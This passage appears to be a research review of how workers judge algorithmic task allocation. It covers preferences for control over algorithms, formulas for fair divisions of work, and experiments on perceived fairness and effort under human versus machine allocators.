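Some experiments directly measure how people weigh control against results. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three such experiments, in which people said whether they would rather have an algorithm or a human expert decide for them. The abstract gives 841 participants in total, but the three samples described in the paper add up to 631.

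Each participant read descriptions of two options, an algorithm and an expert. The researchers varied whether each option gave the participant control over the final decision and whether it promised good or modest results, which produced 16 combinations. With control, the participant would receive a recommendation and could reject it; without control, the algorithm or expert would act automatically. Participants then rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

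In the first experiment, people imagined investing a tenth of their income, with an expected return of 3% or 21%. In the second, people had £1 of real money to invest, with the same expected returns. In the third, people imagined that an algorithm or an expert would choose a romantic date for them, with an accuracy of 75% or 95%. The table shows how many points people's preference moved towards an option when it offered better results or more control.

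| Experiment | Algorithm: better results | Algorithm: more control | Expert: better results | Expert: more control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 2.40 | 0.50 | 2.13 | 0.67 |
| Investing, real money | 2.04 | not significant | 1.85 | not significant |
| Dating, imagined | 1.30 | 1.70 | 1.21 | 1.69 |

People mostly chose whichever investment option promised more money, but for dates, control mattered more than accuracy. Their average preference was 5.55, clearly in favour of the algorithm, when only the algorithm let them decide whether to accept the date, and 2.22 when only the human expert did. People were willing to rely on an algorithm for something very personal as long as they could turn down its choice.

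The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the amounts the researchers chose. A return of 21% is seven times as large as 3%, so it would be odd to refuse it for a veto. People might care more about control if the choice were between 9% and 10%. A veto was also worth very little with only £1 at stake, so the second experiment does not show that people would give up control over their savings.

Control had a small but significant effect when people imagined investing and no detectable effect when they invested real money. The two results are close enough that chance could explain the difference, but they add to the doubts about imagined scenarios, because people may overstate how much they care about control when they have nothing to lose. Tausch and Kluge defend their own scenario by citing a meta-analysis on explanations for decisions, which found similar correlations in studies with imagined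 and real situations. Their laboratory study supports the scenario's results better, because people doing real work also reported more autonomy when they allocated the tasks.

Task allocation probably falls somewhere between investing and dating. The benefit of a faster schedule is easy to measure, but the schedule also determines who bends down all day and who works beside a friend. A worker might happily let a program decide the order of deliveries but still want a veto over being moved to the cold store.

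### When a small say is enough

Giving people a veto or a limited right to make changes has much less downside for a team than having them plan everything. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested how much control people need before they will use an imperfect algorithm. Participants forecast how well students would do on a standardised test, and could use either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. They were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they were more satisfied with the process.

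People who could adjust a forecast by only two percentile points were about as willing to use the model as those who could adjust it by ten. They seemed to want some control, but not necessarily a lot.

Participants also forecast more accurately when they could adjust the model, mainly because more of them used it. Accuracy can improve this way even if the adjustments make the model worse. In an invented example, the model is wrong by 10 points on average and people alone are wrong by 14. If 40% of people use the model when they cannot change it, the average error is 12.4 points. If letting people make small changes raises that share to 70% but adds half a point to the model's error, the average error falls to about 11.6. The limit on changes matters because larger changes could cancel the benefit of using the model.

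This gain depends on people being free to reject the algorithm. A warehouse worker who has to follow the algorithm's plan already uses it every time, so letting them make small changes cannot increase its use. Allowing changes could still help if the worker has information the algorithm lacks, or if having a say makes them work harder.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 studies of human-AI teams and concludes that teams work best when, among other things, users can adjust the AI's autonomy and what they delegate to it as the task changes. The review did not formally assess the quality of the studies, which most often examined performance and trust, so it is weaker evidence about how people feel when they lose control.

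### A say that changes nothing

People can also be more satisfied when they have a say, even if it does not improve the outcome. The lollipop experiment comes close to demonstrating this. Participants who allocated the tasks were more satisfied with the output, even though their choices could not have changed it. Nobody told them that the output was fixed, so they may have assumed that their decisions had contributed to it.

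The factory workers had a real say and felt more in control, but were no more satisfied with the result. They had watched the work, including the mistakes and the slow robot, whereas participants in the lollipop experiment saw only a number. People may find it easier to credit their own decisions with a good result when they cannot see how it came about. If so, the benefit of believing they have a say when they don't would shrink as workers gained experience with the job.

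Employers may still be tempted to offer workers a say that has no effect. A company could ask workers to enter their preferences on a screen and have the scheduling program ignore them. Workers might be more satisfied for a while, and the schedule would be as efficient as before. Having a voice can also make a decision seem fairer. The experiments described here lasted a single session at most, so they cannot show what happens when workers compare notes and realise that nobody's preferences have ever changed the schedule. Workers might well trust the company less than if it had never asked.

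When people have a limited but real say, the pattern can reverse, with larger effects on their work than on how they feel about it. *Effects of Participation in Decision Making on Performance and Employee Attitudes* (2007) is a meta-analysis of 36 studies of quality circles, groups of employees who meet to discuss problems at work and suggest solutions. The circles had small effects on employees' attitudes and moderate effects on job performance. Employees in these groups can pass on what they know about the work, which people can't do through a screen that doesn't use their input.

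An employer can find out which kind of say its workers have by recording the program's original plan and each change a worker requests. If the requests almost never alter the final plan, the workers have very little real authority, however much control they report. If the requests do alter it, the employer can approve a random half of them and compare the results to see whether the workers' changes improve the plan, worsen it or mainly make it more agreeable to follow.

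## Fairness of the shares: how a division of work is judged and computed

When a machine has the authority to allocate tasks, its designers have to give it a formula that expresses fairness as a number, and their choice of formula determines what counts as fair for that team. A human manager, by contrast, can call a division of work fair without saying exactly why.

Designers rarely agree on the formula because people divide things by different norms. *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (2020), a study of healthcare workers' rosters, uses three norms. Equality gives everyone the same share, equity gives shares in proportion to contribution, and need gives more to those who need more. Most shift-scheduling algorithms implicitly assume equality. A nurse who asks for fewer night shifts because of a sick parent is appealing to need. A program that only counts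 night shifts cannot take that into account.

Designers who choose equality still have to decide what to make equal. *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (2025), on allocating work to financial analysts, treats equal numbers of tasks as a basic notion of fairness, but measures fairness as the gap between the analysts with the best and worst allocations. In *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning*, Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues (2025) built a planner that aims to spread popular and unpopular tasks evenly among workers at a car-parts factory. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a scheduler that can limit either the whole team's fatigue or one person's, and notes that researchers still need to consider what a fair allocation is.

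### Five measures of a fair division

Three robotics papers cover most of the ways to measure whether a division of work is fair. *Defining Fairness in Human-Robot Teams* (Chang, Pope and colleagues, 2020) proposed equal workload, equal capability and equal task types for a person working with a robot. *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams* (Chang, Trafton and colleagues, 2021) extended equal workload and equal capability to a team of two people and a robot, and added equal time with the robot. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (Habibian and Losey, 2022) used equal numbers of subtasks and equal effort.

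In the table, a result of zero means a perfectly fair division. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two people, N is the number of tasks and k is the number of team members, including robots.

| Measure | What it makes equal | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | The number of tasks each person does (n) | (n₁ − n₂) / (N / k) |
| Effort | Each member's exertion (d), compared with the team's total (D) | dᵢ − D / k, for each member i |
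| Capability | The share of the tasks a person is best at (S) that they get to do (s) | s₁ / S₁ − s₂ / S₂ |
| Task type | The number of tasks of each type j that each person does | n₁ⱼ − n₂ⱼ, for each type j |
| Time with the robot | The time the robot spends on the same type of task as each person (t) | (t₁ − t₂) / (t₁ + t₂) |

Habibian and Losey measured effort by how far each member had to travel or reach. Chang, Pope and colleagues defined equal task types in words, and the formula here is one way to write their definition.

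Most of these formulas compare the two people and leave the robot out. Chang, Trafton and colleagues justify this with research showing that people judge fairness by comparing themselves with others in a similar situation. A worker may not mind if the robot carries fewer boxes than they do, but may well mind if a colleague does.

### Twelve tasks divided three ways

In a made-up example, two people and a robot have to pack twelve identical orders, and all three can work at the same time. The faster person takes two minutes per order, the slower person five, and the robot three.

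| Rule | Faster person | Slower person | Robot | Team finishes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | 4 orders, 8 min | 4 orders, 20 min | 4 orders, 12 min | 20 min |
| Equal time for the two people | 5 orders, 10 min | 2 orders, 10 min | 5 orders, 15 min | 15 min |
| Fastest completion | 6 orders, 12 min | 2 orders, 10 min | 4 orders, 12 min | 12 min |

Each person could reasonably object to at least one of the rules. If both pack the same number of orders, the slower person finishes 12 minutes after the faster one. Under the fastest plan, the faster person packs three times as many orders as their colleague, perhaps for the same pay. The workload formula gives this plan a score of (6 − 2) / (12 / 3) = 1, which Chang, Trafton and colleagues treat as the most unfair score possible, although the two people's working times differ by only two minutes.

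Giving members equal working time conflicts with finishing quickly here only because they can't split an order. If the team could divide the work freely, all three members could work for about 11.6 minutes each, and no plan would be faster. The MIT scheduler's rule is to keep the busiest member's load small, so it also tends to even out working time. It does not equalize the number of tasks or give people the tasks they like.

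### Which measures match people's judgments?

In the 2020 experiment, 30 people sorted objects with a robot, a job that combined arithmetic with picking things up. Fairness ratings were 27% higher when the robot handled objects as fast as it could, despite being less efficient at this, than when it made no such effort. Chang and colleagues concluded that visible effort matters more than how the tasks are actually divided. But a robot that handles objects also takes over some of the person's share, so people may have been responding to the division. In their comments, some people wanted everyone to do what they were best at, while others wanted everyone to do some of each type of task.

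The 2021 study tested two of the formulas directly. Ninety-five people each watched a one-minute animation in which two workers, Chris and Pat, and a robot prepared a restaurant. Chris was best at moving boxes, Pat was best at cutting flowers, and the robot could do everything equally well. Each team member did six of the 18 tasks. The researchers varied whether Chris and Pat did equal shares of the tasks each was best at, and whether the robot divided its time equally between working alongside each of them or spent it all with Chris.

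Viewers then rated the robot's fairness on each measure from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings when each factor was balanced and when it was unbalanced.

| What people rated | Robot's time balanced | Robot's time unbalanced | Capability balanced | Capability unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the robot's time | 5.59 | 4.17 | 5.33 | 4.51 |
| Fairness regarding capability | 5.55 | 4.11 | 5.61 | 4.14 |

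Both formulas matched people's judgments in that ratings fell when the division became unequal. However, viewers did not judge the two kinds of unfairness separately. When they rated fairness regarding capability, an imbalance in the robot's time lowered their ratings by 1.44 points, almost as much as an imbalance in capability itself (1.47). A program that makes one measure perfectly equal may therefore do little to improve fairness ratings if something else about the arrangement seems unfair.

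The study provides less evidence about the other measures. Viewers agreed that equal work was fair, but they never saw an unequal workload. The robot also chose only its own tasks and did not allocate any to the others, so it influenced them only by leaving them fewer tasks.

A deeper problem with the capability formula is that it treats doing one's best tasks as both a burden and a benefit. In the unbalanced animations, the robot moved half the boxes, so Chris did only half of the tasks he was best at while Pat did all of theirs. Chang and colleagues count this as unfair to Pat, who contributed more of their strength. But they also justify the measure by saying that people prefer tasks they are good at, which would mean that Chris lost out. One viewer thought the robot had "robbed Chris" of the chance to do what he was good at. The formula gives an imbalance of the same size under either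 interpretation, so it can measure the imbalance without showing who was treated unfairly.

### When the people judging are on the team

In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) built a capability measure into a program that allocates work, and asked the people who received the work what they thought. Participants decorated cookies in a virtual bakery. In each round, a simulated robot gave the participant and a teammate one kit each, with either letter cookies, which were quick to decorate, or square-patterned ones, which were slow. Participants believed the teammate was a person in the next room, but it was a software agent whose speed and preferences the researchers had chosen.

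Their first program, the Fair algorithm, gave each person a score from 0 to 1 for how fast they were at each type of cookie and another for how much they liked it. It multiplied these by the number of kits and tried to make the two people's totals equal. The comparison program, the Efficient algorithm, considered only speed.

A simulation predicted that people would give the Fair algorithm the highest possible fairness rating, 7. The six participants gave it an average of 3.33, and gave the Efficient algorithm 2.67. They rated the Fair algorithm slightly lower than the Efficient one on capability (3.67 and 4.00), the measure it was supposed to equalise. Equalising capability gave the most capable participants less of the work they were best at, when they wanted more of it.

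The capability measure therefore matched the judgments of onlookers in 2021 but not those of team members in 2025. The difference is plausible, but six people are too few to establish it, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. The two studies also used different tasks and different versions of the formula, and a robot handed out the work only in the later study.

Habibian and Losey found another difference between watching and taking part. Fifty people watched pairs of simulated teams and chose which they would rather join. They chose teams with equal numbers of subtasks 77% of the time, but teams with equal effort only 47%, which is no clear preference. When 11 other people cleared tennis balls off a table with two robot arms, they preferred robots that divided the work fairly by either measure. But working with the unfair robots meant reaching for the farthest ball, or picking up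 two balls instead of one, so participants may have just wanted less work. A version in which the unfairness benefited them would have tested this.

If onlookers and team members judge differently, it matters whom designers ask. Nasuta and colleagues evaluated their factory planner in 16 test sessions with experts from the car industry, who rated it effective. Their rating is evidence that the plans are workable, but workers who spend the week on the heaviest machine might rate the same plans differently.

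### Balancing fairness and speed

After the first experiment, Chang, Baraka and colleagues replaced equality with equity. They took the idea from J. Stacy Adams's theory of 1965, in which a division is fair if everyone gets the same return for what they put in. The resulting Fair-Efficient Algorithm works as follows:

1. **Measure the people.** A practice session gives each person a speed score for each type of task, and a questionnaire gives a preference score.
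2. **Score efficiency.** For a possible division of the kits, the program averages the speed scores of whoever would do each kit. Call this E.
3. **Score each person's return.** It multiplies the number of kits of each type a person would get by how much they like that type, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the person's speed scores.
4. **Compare the returns.** It takes the difference between the two people's returns, ignores the sign, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Call this U.
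5. **Combine the scores.** The division's final score is 0.7 × E + 0.3 × (1 − U).
6. **Plan the deliveries.** The program works out which kit to give each person in each round so that the final score is as high as possible.

Suppose one person's speed scores add up to 1.2 and the other's to 0.9. By this measure, the division is perfectly fair if their preference totals are 4.0 and 3.0, because both returns are 3.33. The faster person gets more of the work they like. Totals of 0.8 and 0.6 would be equally fair, even though both people would spend most of their time on work they dislike. The formula also depends on the weight of 0.7, which is a judgment about how much speed a team should give up for fairness.

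Seven people tried the new algorithm. The researchers gave each of them a slower teammate and designed the cookies so that participants disliked the type they were fastest at. Participants rated the new algorithm 5.14 and the Efficient one 3.71 on how well the robot accounted for preferences. Their ratings of overall fairness were nearly the same, at 5.00 and 4.86. Teams completed 14.45 cookies on average with the new algorithm and 16.30 with the Efficient one. The researchers asked four people which robot they would work with next time, and two chose each robot.

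Chang and colleagues call this promising, but the comparison is weak even for a small study. Participants always worked with the Efficient algorithm first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the ratings. The instructions also told them that only one of the robots considered preferences, which may be why they rated it higher on preferences. The largest change was in the Efficient algorithm's overall rating, which rose from 2.67 in the first experiment to 4.86 in this one, even though its rule was the same. The participants, their teammates and the explanation they received all differed between the experiments, and people may judge a division more kindly when they know its purpose.

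### Guaranteeing everyone a minimum share

A designer can guarantee everyone a minimum share instead of scoring fairness, and have the program assign the rest to improve performance. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, using the game Tetris. Two people played on one board, and an algorithm chose which of them controlled the next seven falling blocks.

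The algorithm did not know in advance who was better. This is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to try each machine often enough to learn which is best, but every turn on a poor machine costs money. A standard solution gives each option an optimistic score:

average result so far + 2 × √(ln T / n)

Here T is the total number of turns and n is the number the player has had. A player with few turns gets a large bonus because there is still little data about them. The algorithm picks the player with the higher score, and as the bonuses shrink, the better player gets nearly all the turns.

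To prevent this, Claure, Chen and colleagues reserved some turns. If each player must get at least a share v, the algorithm divides the game into blocks of 1/v turns and reserves one turn in each block for each player. With a 25% minimum, the first of every four turns goes to one player and the third to the other, and the algorithm awards the second and fourth by score. With a 33% minimum, it awards only one turn in three by score, and with 50% the players alternate. Because the reserved turns come at regular intervals, neither player has to wait until late in the game for their share.

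The researchers analysed 282 players, each of whom played 30 turns with a partner under one of the three minimums. Among the weaker players, those with a 33% minimum trusted the system more than those with 25% (p = 0.037). Trust was also higher with 50% than with 25%, but not significantly (p = 0.061). The evidence is slightly weaker than reported, because the paper gives a p-value of 0.025 for its overall test of trust, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.045.

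The minimum share of turns had no significant effect on how fair players thought the division was. Some weaker players accepted fewer turns because the aim was a high team score, and one wrote that the better player "deserved to play more pieces." But with the 25% minimum, weaker players rated their own share less fair than stronger players did (3.97 and 4.82 out of 7). Trust and perceived fairness can evidently change separately, so a designer who measures only one may miss a problem with the other.

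Team scores did not differ significantly between the three guaranteed minimums, and the median was higher when turns were more equal. A guarantee could still lower the score. Suppose the stronger player scores 10 points a turn and the weaker one 6, and the weaker player gets only the minimum. The team would average 9.0 points a turn with a 25% minimum, 8.7 with 33% and 8.0 with 50%. The drop from 9.0 to 8.7 is less than 4%, which would be hard to detect when players' scores vary widely. Claure, Kim and colleagues reported a later Tetris experiment in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior* (2022). According to Lab Manager, equal turns led to a worse average score than unequal ones in that experiment. A modest guarantee is therefore easier to defend than full equality when skills differ a lot and the score matters.

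### Satisfying the formula is not enough

People can feel unfairly treated even when a division is mathematically proven to be fair. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, studied Spliddit, a website that divides rent, chores, goods and credit with algorithms from economics. To divide chores, Spliddit asks each person how many times they would do one chore to avoid doing another once. It then assigns the chores so that everyone's workload is equal by their own valuation.

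In a laboratory study with 55 people, about 30% considered their own share less than fair, and 36% considered the group's result less than fair. The proofs assume that people state their preferences accurately and want the best outcome for themselves, but participants made mistakes when they turned preferences into numbers, and some cared about what others in the group received. Groups that divided chores by discussion considered the result fairer, which suggests that how a group reaches a division also matters.

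A formula that adds up everyone's shares at the end also does not account for when the unfairness happened. In *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot* (2026), Claure, Narcomey and colleagues had 40 people play a two-minute shooting game against a robot while a second robot helped both sides. When the helper favoured one side for the first minute, its fairness rating fell from 2.88 to 1.92 out of 5. After a minute of equal help, the rating rose only to 2.22, which was not a significant increase. People who received the extra help did not rate the helper as significantly fairer than people who lost out did, so self-interest does not seem to explain the ratings. People might feel differently if their rival were human.

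Expectations also affected the ratings. In a second experiment with 72 people, Claure and colleagues compared ratings after players learned whether they had won a bonus. Among players who had expected even-handed help, a biased robot scored 2.11 and an unbiased one 3.85. Among those who had expected bias, the scores were 2.66 and 3.43, a difference that could be due to chance. Two workers with identical shares may therefore judge them differently if a manager promised only one of them equal treatment.

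An employer who wants to know whether workers find a division fair has to ask them, and should ask both during the work and afterwards. It also helps to look at the answers of faster and slower workers separately, since an average across both could have hidden the weaker Tetris players' complaint.

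## Fairness of the decision process, and what it does to effort

Lee and Baykal's study of chore-sharing groups suggests that a program for allocating work needs more than a good formula. Workers may also care whether anyone listened to them first and whether the program treats everyone alike.

### Being heard

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker compared court procedures and distinguished two kinds of control a disputant can have. *Process control* is influence over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. *Decision control* is influence over the ruling itself. In an adversarial trial, each side presents its case and a judge or jury decides, so the parties have process control but not decision control. Participants in Thibaut and Walker's experiments tended to find the adversarial procedure fairer than one in which the court gathered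 the evidence, even when they lost.

In the warehouse, a worker who can tell the scheduling program that their wrists hurt has some process control, while one who can change the plan has decision control, which is close to decision authority. An employer can therefore give workers process control and still leave the program with authority over the plan.

Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control because it helped them get a better result. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this explanation in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter set students a goal for a work task. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter settled the goal, some only afterwards, and others not at all.

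Students who spoke before the goal was set judged the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards, too late to change the goal, still judged it fairer than those who never spoke. Feeling in control explained only part of the benefit of speaking. The hope of a better result can explain why speaking early helped most, but it can't explain the benefit of speaking too late. Students may have taken the invitation to speak as a sign of respect.

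Having a say makes a procedure seem fairer partly because it makes people feel more in control, though it also seems to have a direct effect. The way researchers measure fairness strengthens this link between perceived control and perceived fairness. A widely used questionnaire by Jason Colquitt (2001) measures procedural fairness partly with questions about whether people could express their views and influence the outcome, so people who feel in control will score higher on fairness almost by definition.

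Besides valuing a voice, people consider a process fairer when it is consistent, uses accurate information and is free from bias, as Strobel (2025) notes in *The impact of process automation on performance*. A scheduling program may be consistent but have no way to receive information about a worker's wrist problems. Replacing a manager with a program could therefore make the process seem either more or less fair. Strobel describes a study by Min Kyung Lee (2018) in which people who read about decisions at work rated algorithms and human managers as equally fair for mechanical tasks, but algorithms as less fair for tasks that seemed to need human judgment.

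Most experiments that compare human and machine decision-makers give the worker no voice in either case, so they are better tests of whether a machine seems impartial than of whether people miss being heard.

### The same work from a person or a machine

Fairness heuristic theory, as Choi and Chao (2024) explain in *For Me or Against Me?*, suggests why a fair process might increase effort. Working hard for an organisation can earn people a secure place in it, but it also exposes them to exploitation. They cannot easily tell which will happen, so they decide how hard to work based on how fair the organisation seems overall.

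The strongest evidence that a machine can benefit from this comes from a warehouse run by the Chinese company Alibaba. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) studied workers who collected products from shelves using pick lists. A random half of the workers got their lists from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, and the rest got theirs from a human distributor. According to Olin Blog, the distributor secretly followed the same algorithm, and the researchers collected performance data on 4,486 lists.

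Workers with the machine rated the process 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations fairer than workers with a human distributor did. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average worker in the machine group would have rated the process higher than about 83% of the human group did. The machine group also picked items 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently. The effects lasted beyond the first day, and Bai and colleagues found them again in a second experiment with different warehouse workers.

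Both groups received work by the same rule, so better allocation cannot explain the difference. A human distributor could give an easy list to a friend, and workers have little way of checking. They may suspect this even of a distributor who treats everyone equally, whereas a machine has no personal relationships with them. UCLA Anderson Review quotes the researchers' conclusion that "the framing of work assignment affects operational efficiency."

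Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that Bai attributes the faster picking to the increase in perceived fairness. This is plausible, but the experiment varied who handed out the lists, not how fair workers felt the process was. Workers who got their lists from a person might have slowed down to chat, or disliked taking orders from a colleague. The experiment is good evidence that the machine increased both perceived fairness and speed, but weaker evidence that perceived fairness made workers faster.

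### Bad news from a machine

Whether people think an AI is fairer than a human may depend on whether the decision favours them. In six experiments with 2,794 people in total, Choi and Chao compared reactions to decisions by humans and by AI. In one, 177 students imagined a dispute with another intern over credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. Those who lost rated an AI system 0.72 points fairer than a human manager on a seven-point scale. The difference was not significant among those who won. An experiment with 421 American adults gave a similar result, with the AI rated 0.53 points fairer after an unfavourable decision.

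Study 4 measured performance instead of reactions to an imagined dispute. 218 students clicked on dots as quickly as they could, believing that either an AI or a research assistant would assess their practice round. All of them were told that their score was unsatisfactory, whatever it was, and had to do five more practice rounds before the final round. Students thought the AI was fairer than the research assistant, and those who thought their assessor was fairer scored higher in the final round, after adjusting for their initial scores. The statistical model therefore showed a positive indirect effect of AI assessment on performance through perceived fairness.

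However, Choi and Chao do not report a reliable total effect, so the experiment does not show that students performed better when an AI assessed them. Another effect may cancel the indirect one. For example, if the AI's apparent fairness raised scores by two dots but students cared less about impressing an AI and lost two dots, the two groups would score the same. The students also rated fairness after the final round, so those who had just done well may have been more forgiving towards whoever had made them practise.

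The AI's advantage seems to come partly from people's belief that it has no emotions. In the same experiment, this belief and the belief that the AI was objective both helped explain the higher fairness ratings, but only the belief about emotions helped explain the indirect effect on performance. An AI that shows less emotion could therefore seem fairer when delivering bad news, although a worker who wants to discuss a problem might prefer one that seems to care.

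Choi and Chao also conclude that a warning about AI bias removes the AI's advantage. They asked 1,092 people to imagine that an AI or a human manager had refused them a bonus, and warned some of them that AI can copy human biases. The paper reports a difference of only 0.01 points between the human manager and the AI with a warning, but because of how the researchers coded the groups, this figure compares the AI with the average of all three groups. Recalculating from their coefficients puts the AI about 0.29 points above the manager without the warning and 0.16 points above with it. The warning may have halved the advantage, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether it removed the advantage or had no effect.

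### When the allocator serves a team

The warehouse pickers and the students each worked alone under someone else's direction. Claure and colleagues' 2022 Tetris experiment was closer to a true team, because pairs of players shared a board and a score. The 232 participants believed that either another person or an AI was deciding who controlled each falling block, but an algorithm always decided, giving each player about 10%, 50% or 90% of the turns.

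| Share of turns | Fairness of the shares (out of 5) | Fairness of the process (out of 5) | Player's score per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.81 | 2.80 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 3.66 | 3.41 | 10.1 |
| 90% | 3.84 | 3.47 | 27.8 |

Players with few turns rated both the shares and the process as less fair. They knew very little about the process, so they probably judged it by the small share they received. If workers do the same, employers may struggle to persuade them that an allocation program is fair while it keeps giving them the worst work.

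Whether players believed the allocator was a person or an AI made no significant difference to either fairness rating. Among players who got the fewest turns, those who believed the allocator was human rated the process 0.15 points less fair. Choi and Chao would expect a difference in this direction, but it could easily be due to chance. The study would probably have detected a difference as large as the one at Alibaba. Claure and colleagues suggest that the allocator's identity may have mattered so little because the game was cooperative. The players also had no history with the supposed human allocator, so they had less reason to suspect favouritism than workers who see the same distributor every day.

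Players with the fewest turns also scored least per turn. They may have stopped trying, but a player who gets one turn in ten also gets little practice and has to play on a board someone else arranged. Teams with unequal turns averaged 896 points, compared with 548 for teams with equal turns. Claure and colleagues call this difference highly significant, but their regression gives a difference of 194 points with a standard error of 175, which is not significant. The experiment does not show that unequal turns help a team, but it gives no sign that one player's sense of unfairness lowered the team's score.

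Claure and colleagues also report that the allocator's identity affected how dominant a partner seemed to players who got most of the turns. But the paper gives opposite directions for this effect in different places, so the finding is not a safe basis for conclusions about how machines affect relationships within a team.

### Lower effort without a loss of fairness

Strobel, at Hamburg University of Technology, tested whether automating a bonus decision changes how much effort workers give. She recruited 508 people online and paired each worker with a manager. Workers started with 120 points, worth a cent each, and chose how many to give up as "effort." The manager earned two points for every point a worker gave. Workers who reached a threshold set by the manager also received a bonus of 120 points, which the experimenter paid.

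The manager set the threshold in both processes, after seeing the worker's effort in the ordinary one and beforehand, with no way to change it, in the automated one. Automation therefore removed only the manager's freedom to respond to the worker's effort. Each worker decided how much to give under both processes.

Workers gave about 10.7 points less under the automated process. They did not seem to find it less fair, since 81% called it fair, compared with 84% for the ordinary process. They were also about equally likely to expect a bonus, Strobel's measure of trust in the process. Neither difference was significant, so perceived fairness and trust do not explain why effort fell.

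Workers' expectations are a better explanation for the drop in effort. They expected the threshold to be about 10.7 points lower under the automated process, and they reduced their effort by almost exactly that amount. Strobel suggests that they may have hoped managers would set a lower threshold to make up for the rigid process. But managers set similar thresholds under both processes, so some workers risked losing a $1.20 bonus to save about 10 cents. Telling workers the threshold might have prevented this, even if the process seemed no fairer to them.

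The fairness question allowed only yes or no, so it could have missed a mild difference. Giving up points also differs from doing tiring work. Still, the result shows that workers can reduce their effort after a change in the decision process without feeling unfairly treated.

### Higher effort under a process people dislike

In a 2025 experiment, *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling gave 244 workers 90 seconds per round to move sliders to the exact middle of a line. Workers earned money for each correct slider, and their manager earned the same amount. Before each of five rounds, either the manager or an algorithm decided whether to impose a minimum. The minimum was 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group, and workers who fell short of it earned nothing.

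Workers with a human manager placed about 2.4 more sliders correctly when the manager imposed a minimum (the average was about 28 per round). A minimum imposed by the algorithm made almost no difference. But the evidence that people respond differently to human and algorithmic control is borderline (p = 0.058). The analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which covered only the first round, showed no effect of either kind of control.

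When there was a minimum, workers performed equally well under the manager and the algorithm. Workers without a minimum placed about two fewer sliders if the manager, rather than the algorithm, had decided not to set one. Some of this gap may have existed from the start, since the group that later worked under the algorithm had averaged 23.6 sliders in an earlier round without any control, against 21.8 for the other group.

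Workers considered it less fair to impose a minimum than not to, whether a human or the algorithm decided. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated imposing one at 61 for fairness when a human decided and 63 when the algorithm did, and they rated not imposing one at 81 in both cases. Yet with the minimum, output rose under human control and stayed about the same under the algorithm, when it should have fallen if perceived fairness determined effort here.

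The workers' pay may explain why, since a worker who slowed down in protest would have lost as much money as the manager. Afterwards, the workers played a game in which they could send the manager some of their points, which the experimenters tripled, and hope to get some back. Those who had worked under a minimum were less likely to send anything, although the average amount sent did not fall significantly. They may have shown their distrust in the game because withholding points, unlike slowing down, carried no certain loss.

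The paper's abstract links this loss of trust to human control, but the researchers found no difference when they compared human and algorithmic control. The experiment therefore does not show that an employer can protect trust by letting an algorithm impose the same demands. After adjusting for output and other factors, the researchers also found higher reported exhaustion among workers under the algorithm, but the raw averages were nearly identical (4.35 and 4.33 out of 7).

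### Choosing a machine and disliking its decisions

People may want an algorithm to decide and then be less happy with its decisions. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), participants earned tokens through luck, effort and talent. A human or an algorithm then decided how to redistribute the tokens between two participants. The participants had no say in the decision, but some could choose who made it.

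Participants chose the algorithm about 63% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan expected this preference to depend on whether the human might be biased, so in some sessions they told the human decision-maker which of two paintings each participant preferred, a standard way to create a weak sense of group membership. This information made no difference, and participants still chose the algorithm 64% of the time. A shared taste in paintings may have been too trivial to make anyone worry about favouritism.

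After seeing the decisions, participants judged the human and algorithmic ones equally fair but were slightly more satisfied with the human ones. The algorithm's design probably contributed to this, because it picked decisions at random in proportion to how 506 people had said they would divide each kind of token. For example, if one person had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, the algorithm left the tokens as they were about 76% of the time and split them equally about 22% of the time.

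Each of the algorithm's decisions made sense separately, but together they might not follow any principle. For example, the algorithm could split the tokens one person had worked for and let the other person keep all the tokens they had won by luck. Participants tolerated many divisions that differed from their own ideal, but reacted strongly to those that fitted no recognisable idea of fairness. An algorithm can therefore be impartial and still seem arbitrary. If workers voted on whether to adopt a scheduling program, the vote would measure their hopes for it, so the employer would need to ask them again once they had worked under its schedules.

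### When a fairer process might increase effort

The results of these experiments may differ partly because the effect depends on who gains from the decision, whether the machine seems more impartial than the person it replaces, and whether workers can change their effort without making themselves worse off.

Algorithms may be most useful for making unwelcome decisions. Strobel describes an experiment by Corgnet (2023) in which workers tended to react more negatively to being dismissed by a human than by an algorithm. Those who kept their jobs generally performed better if a human had chosen them, although for most tasks this difference was not significant. A program might therefore be a good way to assign the night shift, while it might be better for a manager to choose who gets a task that everyone wants.

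The same advantage could help employers treat people badly. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) found that people may accept worse terms from an AI manager without losing motivation. An employer who looked only at effort and complaints could wrongly conclude that those terms were fair.

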